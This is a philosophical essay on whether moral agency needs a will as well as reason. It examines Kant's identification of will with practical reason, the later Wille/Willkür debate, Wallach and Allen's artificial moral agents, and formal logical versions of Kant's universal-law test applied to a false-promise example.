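# Does Moral Agency Require a Will? Reason, Will and Autonomy in Humans and Machines

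## The question and its terms

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong, as opposed to merely causing good or harm. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity requires. Some hold that reason is enough, so a being that can work out what it ought to do, and grasp why, is a moral agent. Others hold that it also needs a will, the power to commit itself to doing what it has worked out, and that this will must in some sense govern itself. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of how reason, will and self-government fit together, and much of the later discussion uses his vocabulary. For most of its history the disagreement concerned human beings, but it now extends to computers because engineers build systems that reason about moral questions and act with little supervision.

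Suppose a being answers every moral question correctly. A child is drowning in a shallow pond a few steps away, and a bystander asks the being what it ought to do. It replies that it ought to wade in and pull the child out, and it can explain why a life matters far more than wet clothes. But it stays where it is, even though it is not paralysed and has made no mistake about the facts.

Delphi, an experimental program from the Allen Institute for AI, was close to this being. It took a description of a situation and returned a short moral verdict, and it did nothing else. In the Carnegie Council's conversation *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled that it sometimes judged badly. It condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and it accepted genocide as a way of saving a certain number of people. If better training had removed every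 such failure of judgment, Delphi's advice would always have been right, but it would have had no more tendency to act on that advice than before.

The being at the pond could fall short in several ways. The verdict might not move it at all, in which case it has no motive. It might feel some pull but never decide to go in, and so form no intention. It might form the intention but fail to start, or start and give up halfway. Even if it rescued the child, someone could ask whether the rescue was its own act or only the execution of a rule its maker had installed. Humans are prone to most of these failures too, so the case raises questions about both humans and machines.

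### Agent, reason, will

A moral agent is a being whose own acts count as right or wrong, and whom others can hold answerable for them. In a review of *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, Beavers contrasts moral agents with a toaster that catches fire and burns down a house. The toaster causes the fire, but it is defective, not immoral. Moral agents differ from moral patients, the beings to whom agents owe moral consideration. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

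Practical reason is the capacity to work out what to do, as opposed to what to believe. We use it to decide whether to throw the child a rope, not to judge whether the rope will reach. Moral verdicts are harder to classify. "I ought to wade in" looks like the conclusion of practical reasoning, but it could also be one more well-founded belief, like "the pond is shallow". How we classify it affects what we think has gone wrong at the pond.

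The will is the capacity to set oneself to act on a principle or a decision. This definition leaves open whether the will differs from practical reason, because philosophers disagree about that. It also leaves open whether the will is free. A being might set itself to act even though earlier causes fixed its choice, and whether such a choice is free enough for moral responsibility is a separate problem.

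### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomy" causes more confusion than any of these terms. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, traces it to the Greek words for "self" and "law". The Greeks applied it to cities and states that made their own laws. Kant applied the idea to persons, and on White's account his model was the political sovereign, who makes law and answers to no outside authority. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it is governed by a law that it gives itself through reason. The opposite is heteronomy, in which something other than the agent's own reason governs the will, such as an inclination or another person's command.

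Engineers use "autonomy" in a much more modest sense. Operational autonomy means working without moment-to-moment human direction. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, describes the usual sense in AI research, in which programmers give a system objectives, rewards and constraints, and the system learns for itself how to act across a wide range of situations. Such a system may surprise its builders, but it has not given itself its objectives.

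Neither kind of autonomy implies the other. A robot vacuum cleaner can work all day unsupervised, but no one thinks it legislates for itself. A prisoner whose guards decide when he eats, sleeps and walks has almost no operational autonomy, yet he may refuse to inform on a friend because he holds himself to a principle, which is the sort of autonomy Kant had in mind. White points out that the two meanings conflict in the phrase "moral governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin uses for a pre-programmed guidance system in a military robot. By Kant's standard, a machine under such a governor is not autonomous and therefore not a moral agent.

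Autonomy also has an everyday sense, personal autonomy, which means running one's own life. This only partly overlaps with Kant's sense. As *Kantian Challenges for the Bioenhancement of Moral Autonomy* (2018) notes, Kant accepted that not every context is a moral one, so a person can exercise personal autonomy without exercising moral autonomy, as people usually do when choosing a career.

### Many mechanisms and a missing will

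Wallach, who worked at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, approached these questions by asking, with Allen, what it would take to build an artificial moral agent, their term for a computer system that takes moral considerations into account in its choices. Using this term does not settle whether such a system is a moral agent in the full sense. Anyone building one must supply every working part, including those that a philosopher writing about human beings can take for granted.

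This led Wallach to complain in 2010 that philosophers and cognitive scientists tend to single out one mechanism as the source of moral decisions, such as reasoning, moral sentiment, intuition or an inborn moral grammar. White quotes his alternative, in which a moral agent functions as an "integrated being" whose moral acumen comes "from a host of cognitive mechanisms". On this view, the many considerations either merge into a composite feeling or conflict, and a conflict prompts further attention and reflection. A year earlier, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach had partly blamed moral philosophers, whose "excessive stress on the importance of moral reasoning" had in his view fragmented the understanding of moral decisions.

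Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), describe how LIDA, a computer model of human cognition developed by the computer scientist Stan Franklin, might handle a moral problem. They first list the objections they expect, including, in a single sentence, that moral philosophers might find no Kantian "autonomy" or "will" in the agent and conclude that it is "not really engaged in moral reflection". Such a critic would be denying that the machine reflects morally at all, which is a stronger claim than that it is not answerable for its acts. They do not try to rebut this objection. They reply that no "one or two dedicated mechanisms" could account for how people judge and act morally, and that a model of how the many mechanisms work together is worth having whatever the critics say.

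This is a reasonable defence of the project, but it doesn't answer the objection. A Kantian can agree that moral judgment draws on dozens of mechanisms and still ask which of them, or which combination, amounts to a will. The paper does give an account of volitional decision making, but it uses "volitional", following the psychologist William James, to mean that the agent decides consciously and after deliberation. An agent could be volitional in this sense even if every principle it deliberates with comes from somebody else. The paper can therefore consistently describe an agent's volition and allow that the agent may have no Kantian will, but it doesn't explain how the two are related.

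White reads the "integrated being" as a decidedly Kantian portrait of autonomous agency. That seems too generous, because integration means that an agent's parts work together, and they could do so to serve greed or a programmer's instructions. Kant also requires the agent to give itself a law.

### Faculties beyond reason

Wallach and Allen name much of what they think reasoning leaves out. They call these supra-rational faculties, which Wallach defines as "mental faculties beyond the ability to reason". Wallach (2007) discusses five of them in an early talk.

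Wallach begins with emotion and asks whether the emotional system provided the structure on which human reasoning developed. Likes and dislikes shape what a person thinks worth considering. He separates having emotions from reading them: a robot that looks after elderly people may not need feelings, but it must recognise confusion on a face. Sociability is the ability to pick up social cues and respond with cues that others understand. Embodiment means having a body and moving through the world with it. Wallach thinks some forms of moral reasoning require this, so a disembodied computer could manage driverless trains or investments but not every decision that involves dealing directly with people. A theory of mind is the recognition that other people have minds of their own, with beliefs and intentions that may differ from one's own. The last of the five is consciousness, which engineers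 approach through functions such as planning, imagining and being aware of an outside world.

Later lists are longer. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, add empathy and an understanding of what symbols mean, and say that more capabilities might be added. They do not claim that every machine needs all these capabilities, since a system with a narrow job faces only a narrow range of moral demands. The 2010 paper also mentions a sense of self as a probable requirement for full moral agency.

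The will is not on these lists, and it would be an odd addition. Most of the faculties improve what an agent notices and how well it judges. If the being at the pond acquires a theory of mind, it will know how frightened the child is, and sociability will let it hear the bystander's question as a plea, but it may still stand there. A better body would not help either, because no physical limitation is stopping it from acting.

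Emotion is the hardest case, because feelings move people as well as inform them. Wallach mentions that the Scottish philosopher David Hume found motivating power in moral sentiments. Pity might well move the being to go into the water. But a feeling that prompts an act is not the same as the capacity to set oneself to act, since people also feel pity and walk past, or feel none and help because they have decided to.

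Wallach and Allen discuss free will elsewhere, as a condition of full moral agency. According to Beavers, the fourth chapter of *Moral Machines* counts it among the ingredients of such agency, along with consciousness and understanding, but sets all three aside for engineering purposes, on the ground that "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" to the practical design of such systems. In a later talk, Wallach explains the underlying scheme, which places full moral agency beyond two other levels. In operational morality, designers foresee the situations a system will meet and program its responses. In functional morality, the system must weigh moral considerations itself, because nobody could foresee every situation. The philosopher James Moor draws a similar line in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, between "explicit" ethical agents, which make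 moral judgments and can sometimes justify them, and "full" ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor adds that robot ethics can make progress without settling whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent. That is true of the engineering, but it leaves open whether the line between full moral agents and the rest is in the right place.

Wallach's later work moves some way towards character. Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, argue that highly capable AI systems can be dependably safe only if they embody something like virtue, and that goals, preferences and utility functions have no ethical significance in themselves. Virtue is usually understood as a settled disposition to act well, not only to judge well, so this proposal comes closer to addressing the gap at the pond than the list of faculties did.

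### Two questions and four answers

The question of whether moral agency requires a will is easily confused with the question of how a will could arise from reasoning, memory, emotion and the rest of cognition. The first concerns the conditions for holding a being answerable, and no experiment alone could settle it. The second is partly a matter for psychology and computer science. A philosopher might be certain that agency requires a will and have no idea how brains produce one. An argument that draws on both questions must use "will" in the same sense throughout. If moral agency requires Kantian autonomy, for example, showing that a machine can deliberate and select an action does not show that it meets the requirement, because Kantian autonomy is a different capacity.

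There are four possible positions, and a small change to the example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an engineer connects the being's verdicts to its limbs, so that whenever it concludes "I ought to do this", its body does it. The being now wades in and saves the child. Has it acquired a will?

On one view, the will is just practical reason at work, so the original being was a defective reasoner. It had true beliefs about duty, but its conclusions never guided its actions the way practical conclusions do. The engineer's connection repairs this defect only if the being's own grasp of the principle now guides the act, rather than the wiring merely triggering a movement. This view has difficulty explaining weakness of will, in which people seem to reason all the way to "I ought to stop drinking" and then pour another glass. A defender must hold either that their reasoning was incomplete or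 that something else overpowered it.

Weakness of will is much easier to explain if the will is a separate faculty that can accept or reject what reason recommends. A review of *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related disagreement. On one view, rational agents feel the attraction of their reasons before they form any intention. On what the reviewer calls the purer Kantian view, agents give moral reasons their motivating force when they decide to act on them. If the Kantian view is right, deciding plays its own part in motivating action, and the rewired being, which never decides anything, has no will. But a separate will also needs explaining. If it chooses for reasons, it begins to look like practical reason again, and if it chooses for no reason, it is hard to see why anyone should be praised or blamed for its choices.

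A third possibility is that the will is an organisation of simpler processes. Walking is an organisation of balance, vision and muscle control, not an additional ability, and willing might be related in the same way to wanting, planning, remembering and resisting distraction. This fits Wallach's emphasis on many mechanisms better than a separate faculty would. A single wire from verdict to limb is presumably too little organisation, since the being cannot weigh one motive against another or hold to a decision under pressure. It is unclear how much organisation would be enough. Wallach warned in 2007, when discussing consciousness, that engineers break a complex faculty into discrete tasks and find out whether the theory behind the division was right only when they put the pieces back together. The same warning applies to the will. A Kantian would add that a perfectly organised set of inclinations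 is still heteronomous.

The remaining position is that moral agency does not require a will. If a being's acts respond reliably to moral considerations, others can assess those acts, object to them and correct the being, and that may be all answerability requires. The rewired being would then be a moral agent, or nearly one. Defenders of this position have to explain how such a being differs from a toaster with a reliable safety cut-out, and whether blaming it would be anything more than a way of adjusting it.

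Some of these positions are compatible. The first three concern what a will is, while the fourth concerns whether a moral agent needs one, so a person could hold both that the human will is an organisation of simpler processes and that some moral agents have no will. The sharpest conflict is between treating the will as practical reason and treating it as a separate faculty. Both sides can cite Kant, who used more than one word for the will.

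## How Kant relates the will to practical reason

In 1785 Kant identified the will with practical reason. In the 1790s he first distinguished in print between *Wille*, usually translated "will", and *Willkür*, the power of choice. Older English translations often use "will" for both, which makes Kant look more confused than he was. Interpreters still disagree about whether the 1785 account fits with the later one.

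### Causing things by representing them

Kant begins with the faculty of desire, which animals also have. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), he defines it as the power to cause objects by means of one's representations of them. A baker, for example, makes a loaf because she pictures one. In perception the order is reversed, since a loaf on the table causes her to see it. Fix and Pendlebury, in *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, trace this contrast to a letter Kant wrote in 1772 and use it to explain what makes reason practical. Theoretical reason determines what its object is like, while practical reason also makes the object actual. Accurate judgments about what ought to exist would therefore not be enough to make reason practical in this sense.

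A cat that sees food in its bowl and eats it also has a faculty of desire. Herman, in *The Will and its Objects*, argues that this faculty produces desires rather than storing them ready-made. The smell of fresh bread attracts a hungry person, and the attraction produces a desire to eat. In a rational being, a principle can also produce a desire. Someone who sees that she ought to help a stranger in need may come to want to help without first feeling any pleasure at the prospect.

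Kant calls the activity of this faculty choice when the agent is conscious of being able to bring the object about, and wish when the agent is not. For example, a farmer who knows he can't make it rain can only wish for rain, but he can choose to water the field.

### The will as practical reason

Kant identifies the will with practical reason in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785; 4:412 in the standard German edition). He argues that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, on principles. This capacity is a will. Deriving actions from laws takes reason, so the will is "nothing other than practical reason". For example, a dropped coin falls according to the law of gravity, whereas a shopkeeper who returns an overpayment because she holds that one must not profit from other people's mistakes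 acts on a law as she understands it.

The inference looks too quick. A ship needs a navigator to work out its course, but that does not make the navigator the engine. Fix and Pendlebury quote the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck, who remarked that "practical reason" suggests "something cold and deliberate", while "will" suggests the impulse that goes into acting.

Fix and Pendlebury answer that an engine separate from reason would either fail to understand the principle it acts on or duplicate practical reason. Suppose the shopkeeper's reason concludes "return the coin" and a separate will carries this out. The will would receive the conclusion without the principle behind it, so the act would embody no more awareness of a law than the cat's eating does. The same is true of the being at the pond once an engineer has wired its verdicts to its limbs, because the limbs get the order to wade in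 but not the reason for it. If the shopkeeper's will did grasp the principle, it would be doing what her practical reason already does. The argument shows that something that merely executes orders is not a will in Kant's sense. It is less decisive against a second capacity that understands reason's conclusions and can also reject them, since that capacity would have a job of its own.

Kant identifies the will with practical reason but accepts that people do not always do what reason recommends. In the same passage, he contrasts a will that reason always determines with the human will, which also responds to incentives that may conflict with reason. A perfectly good or "holy" will already wills what the law requires, so "ought" does not apply to it, whereas human beings face the law as an imperative. Kant adds that people sometimes do not know which action is good, and that even when they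 do, their maxims may oppose it. On the *Groundwork*'s account, then, someone can know that she ought to wade in and still stay on the bank.

Later in the book (4:446) Kant describes the will as the kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational. He first defines its freedom negatively, as the ability to produce effects without outside causes determining it. But he argues that every cause works according to some law. The law of a free will cannot be a law of nature, because in nature something else always makes a cause act, so it must be a law that the will gives itself. Kant identifies this law with the principle of acting on maxims that could also be universal laws. He concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

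Ware, in *Kant on Freedom* (2023), points out that this argument depends on ruling out a lawless will. He traces this step to Kant's general principle that everything happens according to a law. A reader who thinks that freedom means being bound by no rule at all will reject the argument at this step.

### Why immoral acts become a puzzle

Suppose the shopkeeper keeps the coin. If her will is practical reason, and the law of practical reason is the moral law, then apparently her will did not keep it, because reason did not recommend keeping it. It is then hard to say what in her did. In a passage that Fix and Pendlebury discuss, the philosopher Thomas Hill spelled out this consequence in order to reject it. Wrongdoers would resemble "animals with complex built-in computers for calculating the best means to satisfaction", and blaming them would make no sense.

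Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early follower of Kant, was one of the first to see the problem. As Ware sets out the reasoning, if the moral law is the causal law of a free will, then a will that is not subject to that law is not free. An evil will is not subject to it, so an evil will is not free and cannot be held accountable. Reinhold thought that Kant's words invited this conclusion, not that Kant accepted it. To amend Kant's account, he defined the will in 1792 as a person's capacity to satisfy or refuse a desire, either according to the practical law or against it. On this definition, reason supplies the law, and the will is the separate capacity to follow it or not.

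Reinhold's problem depends on what "subject to" means. A thief is subject to the law against theft in that it binds him, even though he doesn't obey it. If Kant means only that the moral law binds every free will, the second step is false. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), noticed this double meaning but did not think it could solve Kant's problem. Kant also calls freedom a causality according to immutable laws, which Sidgwick thought must mean that a free will actually follows them.

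Sidgwick objects that Kant used "freedom" for two different things. A person has "good" or "rational" freedom to the extent that reason guides her. "Neutral" or "moral" freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, which a scoundrel exercises as fully as a saint. Kant relies on neutral freedom when he explains how a thief can be responsible for a theft that earlier events made inevitable, and on rational freedom when he equates being free with following reason's law. Sidgwick cites Kant's identification of the will with reason as part of his evidence, since a will that is identical to reason cannot choose between reason and impulse. Kant loses his account of responsibility if he keeps rational freedom, but if he keeps neutral freedom he must give up the idea that people realise their true selves when they obey the moral law and fall under the laws of brute nature when they break it.

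Sidgwick quotes 4:412 as saying that the will is nothing but "pure practical reason", but the word "pure" is not in Kant's sentence. This weakens part of the evidence, because practical reason in general includes working out means to ends. Kant observes that a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are of equal worth as rules for reaching their ends. A poisoner who follows them is using practical reason, so the sentence at 4:412 does not by itself imply that murder is not an act of will. The same difficulty still arises from the claim that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, and from a line Sidgwick quotes from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant does equate a pure will with pure practical reason.

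### Separating will from choice

Kant seems to offer a solution in the 1797 introduction. *Wille* (the will) is the faculty of desire considered in relation to the ground that determines choice, and *Willkür* (the power of choice) is the same faculty considered in relation to action. Laws come from the will, and maxims come from the power of choice. The shopkeeper's *Wille* supplies the law that one must not profit from other people's mistakes, while her *Willkür* adopts the maxim "I will keep overpayments when nobody notices". Kant adds that sensuous impulses affect human choice without determining it. A choice that impulse alone could determine would be what he calls brute choice.

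Many interpreters treat this division as the answer to Reinhold. Fix and Pendlebury report that Hill gives *Wille* the task of legislating and *Willkür* the power to choose between duty and inclination. On this reading, an immoral act is a free choice against a law that the agent's own will lays down. Henry Allison describes the two as the legislative and executive functions of a single faculty. The political comparison helps show that an immoral choice is still an act, just as a government still acts when it breaks its parliament's laws.

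But Kant rejects the simplest version of this reply. Later in the same introduction, in a passage that Fix and Pendlebury quote, he denies that freedom of choice can be defined as the ability to choose for or against the law, though he grants that experience offers many examples of people choosing against it. He says that only freedom in relation to reason's lawgiving is a capacity, and that the possibility of departing from that lawgiving is an incapacity.

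Reinhold published an incredulous response the same year, which Noller and Walsh (2022) summarise. Kant had earlier insisted that freedom extends to immoral acts, so that people can be blamed for them, but now he seemed to confine it to moral ones. Reinhold also called the distinction between will and choice incoherent, because Kant had defined freedom of choice as the ability of pure reason to be practical, and that ability seems to belong to the will.

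Reinhold's alternative also has problems. In 1793 Leonhard Creuzer argued that if a will can choose either way and nothing explains which way it chooses, its choice is mere chance. According to Ware, Creuzer was attacking Kant's account of how people choose a good or evil character, but the objection applies to any power of choice that is equally open to good and evil. Another problem concerns authority. Fix and Pendlebury argue that if the power of choice is as much a capacity to disobey the law as to obey it, then disobeying is not an abuse of that power, although Kant calls it one.

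### One capacity exercised badly

Fix and Pendlebury keep the identity of the will and practical reason, and explain wrongdoing by the difference between a capacity and its exercise. The understanding is a capacity for judging, and its standard is truth. People often judge falsely, but nobody concludes that they have a second capacity for making mistakes. In the same way, the will is a capacity to act from the moral law, and finite beings sometimes exercise it badly. *Willkür* is then a name for the will of a particular person when she is in a position to act, or is acting, rather than a second faculty. Ware similarly calls free choice a one-way power. On his reading, Kant holds that people misuse this power and are responsible for doing so, though no one can explain how the misuse happens.

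This is a fair answer to Sidgwick, because much of what he calls two freedoms can be redescribed as the difference between having a capacity and exercising it well. The thief is accountable because he has the capacity, even though the saint may seem freer because she exercises it well.

The comparison with error is limited, however, because someone who miscounts was trying to count correctly, while the shopkeeper was not trying to be honest. Fix and Pendlebury discuss a related objection from Michelle Kosch, who notes that for Kant the evil person chooses evil, whereas nobody chooses to slip and fall while walking. They accept this and describe evil as a rejection of the will's own principle, possible only for a being that knows the good, but they say a full account would need a separate essay. Rejecting a principle is more than failing to live up to it, and interpreters originally introduced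 a separate power of choice because they wanted to explain such rejection.

Kant's wording favours treating *Wille* and *Willkür* as a single capacity, since he presents them as the faculty of desire seen in two relations and refuses to count disobedience as an ability. But deliberate wrongdoing is easier to describe if they are separate capacities. On both readings, the shopkeeper used a rational capacity when she kept the coin, and natural causes did not simply make her keep it.

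### Taking an incentive into a maxim

Kant explains how this can be so in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he argues that no incentive can move a free will to act unless the person "has incorporated it into his maxim". Scholars call this the incorporation thesis. The shopkeeper's liking for money moves her to keep the coin only when she makes it part of a rule for herself, such as "I will keep what I can get away with". She need not recite the rule, but she must treat her liking for money as a reason to act. The thesis also covers good actions, since for Kant the moral law is itself an incentive, and a person is good only if she has made it her maxim.

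Kant uses the thesis to locate evil in how people rank the moral law and self-love. He thinks everyone takes both into their maxims, and that good and evil people differ in which one they make the condition of the other. A man who tells the truth because it is tiresome to keep his lies consistent behaves just as an honest man does, but he has put self-love first. Kant argues that evil cannot lie in natural inclinations, because nobody is responsible for having them, or in a reason that has thrown off the moral law, because a being that took opposition to the law as its incentive would be devilish, not human. On this account, the wrongdoer wills what he does, as those who separate choice from reason insist, but he also acknowledges the law he subordinates, which is consistent with the view that evil is practical reason gone wrong.

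The thesis does not explain why someone adopts the maxim that accounts for an incentive's moving her. Kant answers that she could freely adopt it only on the ground of a further maxim. He accepts that this series never reaches a first maxim and calls the ultimate ground inscrutable.

Kant also has trouble explaining weakness of will. He describes a frail person who adopts the law into her maxim but finds it weaker than inclination when she has to act. But if inclination cannot move her until she adopts a maxim of acting on it, she must have adopted a second maxim, perhaps one that makes an exception for today, and so she seems more inconsistent than weak.

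Herman thinks that reason plays a role earlier than the thesis suggests, by helping to form what a rational being wants before she chooses. Her choice then responds to reasons that are already there. Interpreters usually present the thesis as saying that an agent has a desire and then decides whether to act on it. If Herman is right, it is a mistake to think of the will as a capacity to choose which fully formed desires to act on.

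### A reasoner that never suspects a moral law

In the same book, Kant lists three predispositions in human nature, and a footnote to the list (6:26) bears directly on whether reasoning is enough for moral agency. Animality covers drives such as self-preservation and sex, which need no reason. Humanity is a self-love that involves comparison, as when people judge their own happiness by looking at others, and it requires reason. Personality belongs to human beings as accountable beings, and is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive. The footnote explains why Kant lists personality separately rather than as part of humanity.

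Kant says that a being's having reason does not imply, at least not "so far as we can see", that its reason can determine the will just by representing its maxims as fit to be universal laws. Even a supremely rational mortal might need incentives from objects of desire to choose anything. It might reflect with complete rationality on the greatest sum of these incentives and on the means to the end they fix, and never suspect that a law could command absolutely. If this law were not "given us from within", no amount of reasoning would produce it or win our will over to it. Yet only this law makes us aware that we are free and accountable.

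Kant's calculator is almost the reverse of the being at the pond, which knows what it ought to do but does nothing. The calculator acts efficiently but is unaware of any moral obligation. It would pull the child out if it was fond of children or expected a reward. Otherwise it would walk on without having miscalculated.

Some Kantians think the footnote is a blunder. In *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013), Kahn reconstructs their argument from Allen Wood's work. Elsewhere in Kant, "humanity" means the rational capacity to set ends. To set and organise ends, a being must judge some things more valuable than others, which requires an awareness of standards of value. For Kant, all such standards rest on morality. Any being that can set ends can therefore recognise the moral law, so there cannot be a perfectly rational calculator that never suspects that the moral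 law exists. The *Groundwork* also supports this conclusion, since it argues that a will free from outside determination is already under moral laws.

Kahn replies that "humanity" has a narrower meaning in *Religion*, where Kant says that the reason involved in humanity is subservient to other incentives. This suggests that it only finds means to ends that desire has supplied. A being with only this instrumental reason does not set ends, is not free even in the negative sense, and has no will as Kant understands it. The *Groundwork* argument starts from a free will, so it does not apply to such a being. Kahn reads the footnote as a reminder of how little we can prove about ourselves. It is logically possible that human beings are beings of this kind, although Kant thinks we cannot rationally believe that we are.

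The text supports this reading well, because in the footnote the calculator's incentives determine its end. But the calculator also adds up its incentives and weighs them against one another, which is more than finding means. The reading won't satisfy someone who doubts that a being could do this without any standard of value, and Kahn concedes that the possibility of purely instrumental reason is contentious. Kant also qualifies his claim with "so far as we can see". He claims only that we cannot derive the capacity for morality from the bare possession of reason, which is weaker than claiming that a perfectly rational amoral being could exist.

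Even the weaker claim counts against the idea that any being that reasons well enough must become a moral agent. As far as anyone can tell, a being could keep getting better at satisfying its desires without ever having a moral thought. But Kant goes on to say (6:28) that personality is rooted in "reason which is practical of itself", so the calculator lacks pure practical reason, not a separate faculty for acting on the conclusions of reasoning. More resolve would only make it pursue its satisfactions more steadily. The footnote therefore gives little support to the view that moral agency needs a will distinct from reason.

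A sceptic might object that Kant uses the word "reason" for something that, by his own account, no reasoning can produce. A law that has to be "given" looks more like a natural endowment, such as sympathy, than a conclusion. A Kantian can answer that the law concerns the form of maxims, meaning whether they could hold for every rational being, and that only reason can represent this form, whereas sympathy responds to particular sufferers. This is a good reason to call the law's content rational, but a weaker reason to think that the motive for obeying it also comes from reason, because a being might understand that a maxim could not be a universal law and still not care.

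## What reasoning alone can compute about right action

Whether a maxim could hold for everyone depends on its form, and computers are good at reasoning about form. A few philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to write programs that apply Kant's test. Given a maxim such as the shopkeeper's "I will keep overpayments when nobody notices", the program would work out whether acting on it is permissible. These attempts show how much of moral judgment needs only deduction and ordinary facts, and what a human still has to supply.

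### Powers's Kantian machine

In an early proposal, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Powers suggested that a machine could sort possible acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency, with the help of subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. His *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) compared three ways to build it. The simplest deduces verdicts directly from facts. The second uses non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch no longer binds if the friend cancels. The third treats deliberation as belief revision, deciding which old beliefs to give up when a new one conflicts with them.

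Powers looked beyond simple deduction because Kant's own arguments rely on extra premises that have exceptions, and in ordinary logic a single exception refutes a general principle. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, recounts Kant's argument that suicide out of self-love contradicts itself because the purpose of self-love is to further life. But even Kant might accept some suicides, such as one that saves the lives of people one loves.

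In the 2011 reprint of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers mainly asks whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation". This is a modest goal, and Powers adds that a great many humans may do no better.

### Olson's logic of willing

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) develops the consistency test in far more detail. Earlier programmers usually gave their systems a list of rules about acts, such as "do not harm". Such a rule forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient until someone adds an exception. It also can't distinguish a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does so for publicity. Olson instead builds in a single moral principle, Kant's Formula of Universal Law, and supplements it with facts about causes and rules about willing.

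The formalism relies mainly on three operators. Wills(a, p) means that agent a wills that p be true. Causes(d, p) means that doing or omitting act d brings p about. For(d, p) is the maxim "I will do d in order to achieve p."

The rules for these operators describe a perfectly rational agent:

- Consistency: whoever wills p does not also will not-p.
- Closure: if p implies q, whoever wills p also wills q.
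- Maxims: whoever acts on For(d, p) does d and wills p, and d is a cause of p.

Closure is much stronger than anything true of human intentions, since a dentist can foresee that drilling will hurt without intending the pain.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant had in mind. Some think a wrong act becomes inconceivable once everybody does it. This account fits false promises, which depend on a practice of promising, but not murder, which needs no such practice. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who ask whether the act would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

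To test a maxim, we suppose that the agent wills its universal version and also wills to act on the maxim in the resulting world, and then we look for a contradiction. If there is one, the maxim is impermissible. An act is obligatory if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, so the test can produce duties as well as prohibitions.

### The false promise

Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel. She is thinking of borrowing it from Jan by promising to repay, though she has no intention of doing so. With slightly simplified symbols, her maxim is:

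M = For(FalsePromise(karli, jan), Money(karli))

The universal version replaces Karli with "everyone" and Jan with "someone". The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

UL(M) = ∀x (Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y FalsePromise(x, y))

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof also needs three background facts, none of which is a moral claim:

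1. ∃x (x ≠ karli ∧ Wills(x, Money(x))). Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
2. ∀x∀y (Causes(Promise(x, y), Money(x)) → Believes(y)). A promise to repay gets the money only if the person who receives it believes it.
3. ∀y (Believes(y) → ¬∃x∃z FalsePromise(x, z)). People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
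|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wills(karli, UL(M)) | Karli wills that everyone who wills travel money makes a false promise. | First step of the test |
| 2 | Wills(karli, ∃x∃y FalsePromise(x, y)) | She wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise. | Fact 1 and closure |
| 3 | Wills(karli, ∀y ¬Believes(y)) | She wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay. | Fact 3 and closure |
| 4 | Wills(karli, ¬Causes(FalsePromise(karli, jan), Money(karli))) | She wills that her own false promise does not get her the money. | Fact 2 and closure |
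| 5 | ¬Wills(karli, Causes(FalsePromise(karli, jan), Money(karli))) | She does not will that it gets her the money. | Consistency |
| 6 | Wills(karli, M) | She wills to act on her maxim. | Second step of the test |
| 7 | Wills(karli, Causes(FalsePromise(karli, jan), Money(karli))) | She wills that her false promise gets her the money. | Rule for maxims and closure |

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. Karli needs false promises to fail for everyone and hers to succeed.

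Olson treats murder in the same way. Suppose Karli plans to kill a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, somebody else who wanted the job would kill Karli, and she would not keep it. But a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life could still save her if every surgeon did the same, so surgery passes the test without a special exception.

In the third case, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has more leisure. The contradiction depends on an additional rule that whoever wills anything is alive. Everyone needs help at some time, if only in infancy, so if Karli wills that nobody help anybody, she wills a world in which she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will her leisure. Olson concludes that she must help somebody at some time. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will. The resulting duty leaves her some latitude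 about whom to help and when, whereas the duty not to make false promises is strict.

Olson's definition of obligation carries over the purpose in the original maxim, so Karli's duty, as formally stated, is to help somebody for the sake of having leisure time. Kant would hardly recognise this as the duty to help others, and it is an awkward result for a logic meant to assess people's reasons as well as their acts.

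### Facts, exceptions and descriptions

The third background fact in the promise case is plainly false. In Olson's version, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust, but banks go on lending even though some borrowers cheat them. Olson does not mention that the third fact also makes Karli's maxim contradict itself even if nobody else adopts it. If she acts on the maxim, she makes a false promise. By the third fact, nobody then believes promises to repay, so by the second, her promise does not get her the money. But the rule for maxims implies that it does. The contradiction therefore arises without the universal law, which is supposed to be the moral part of the test.

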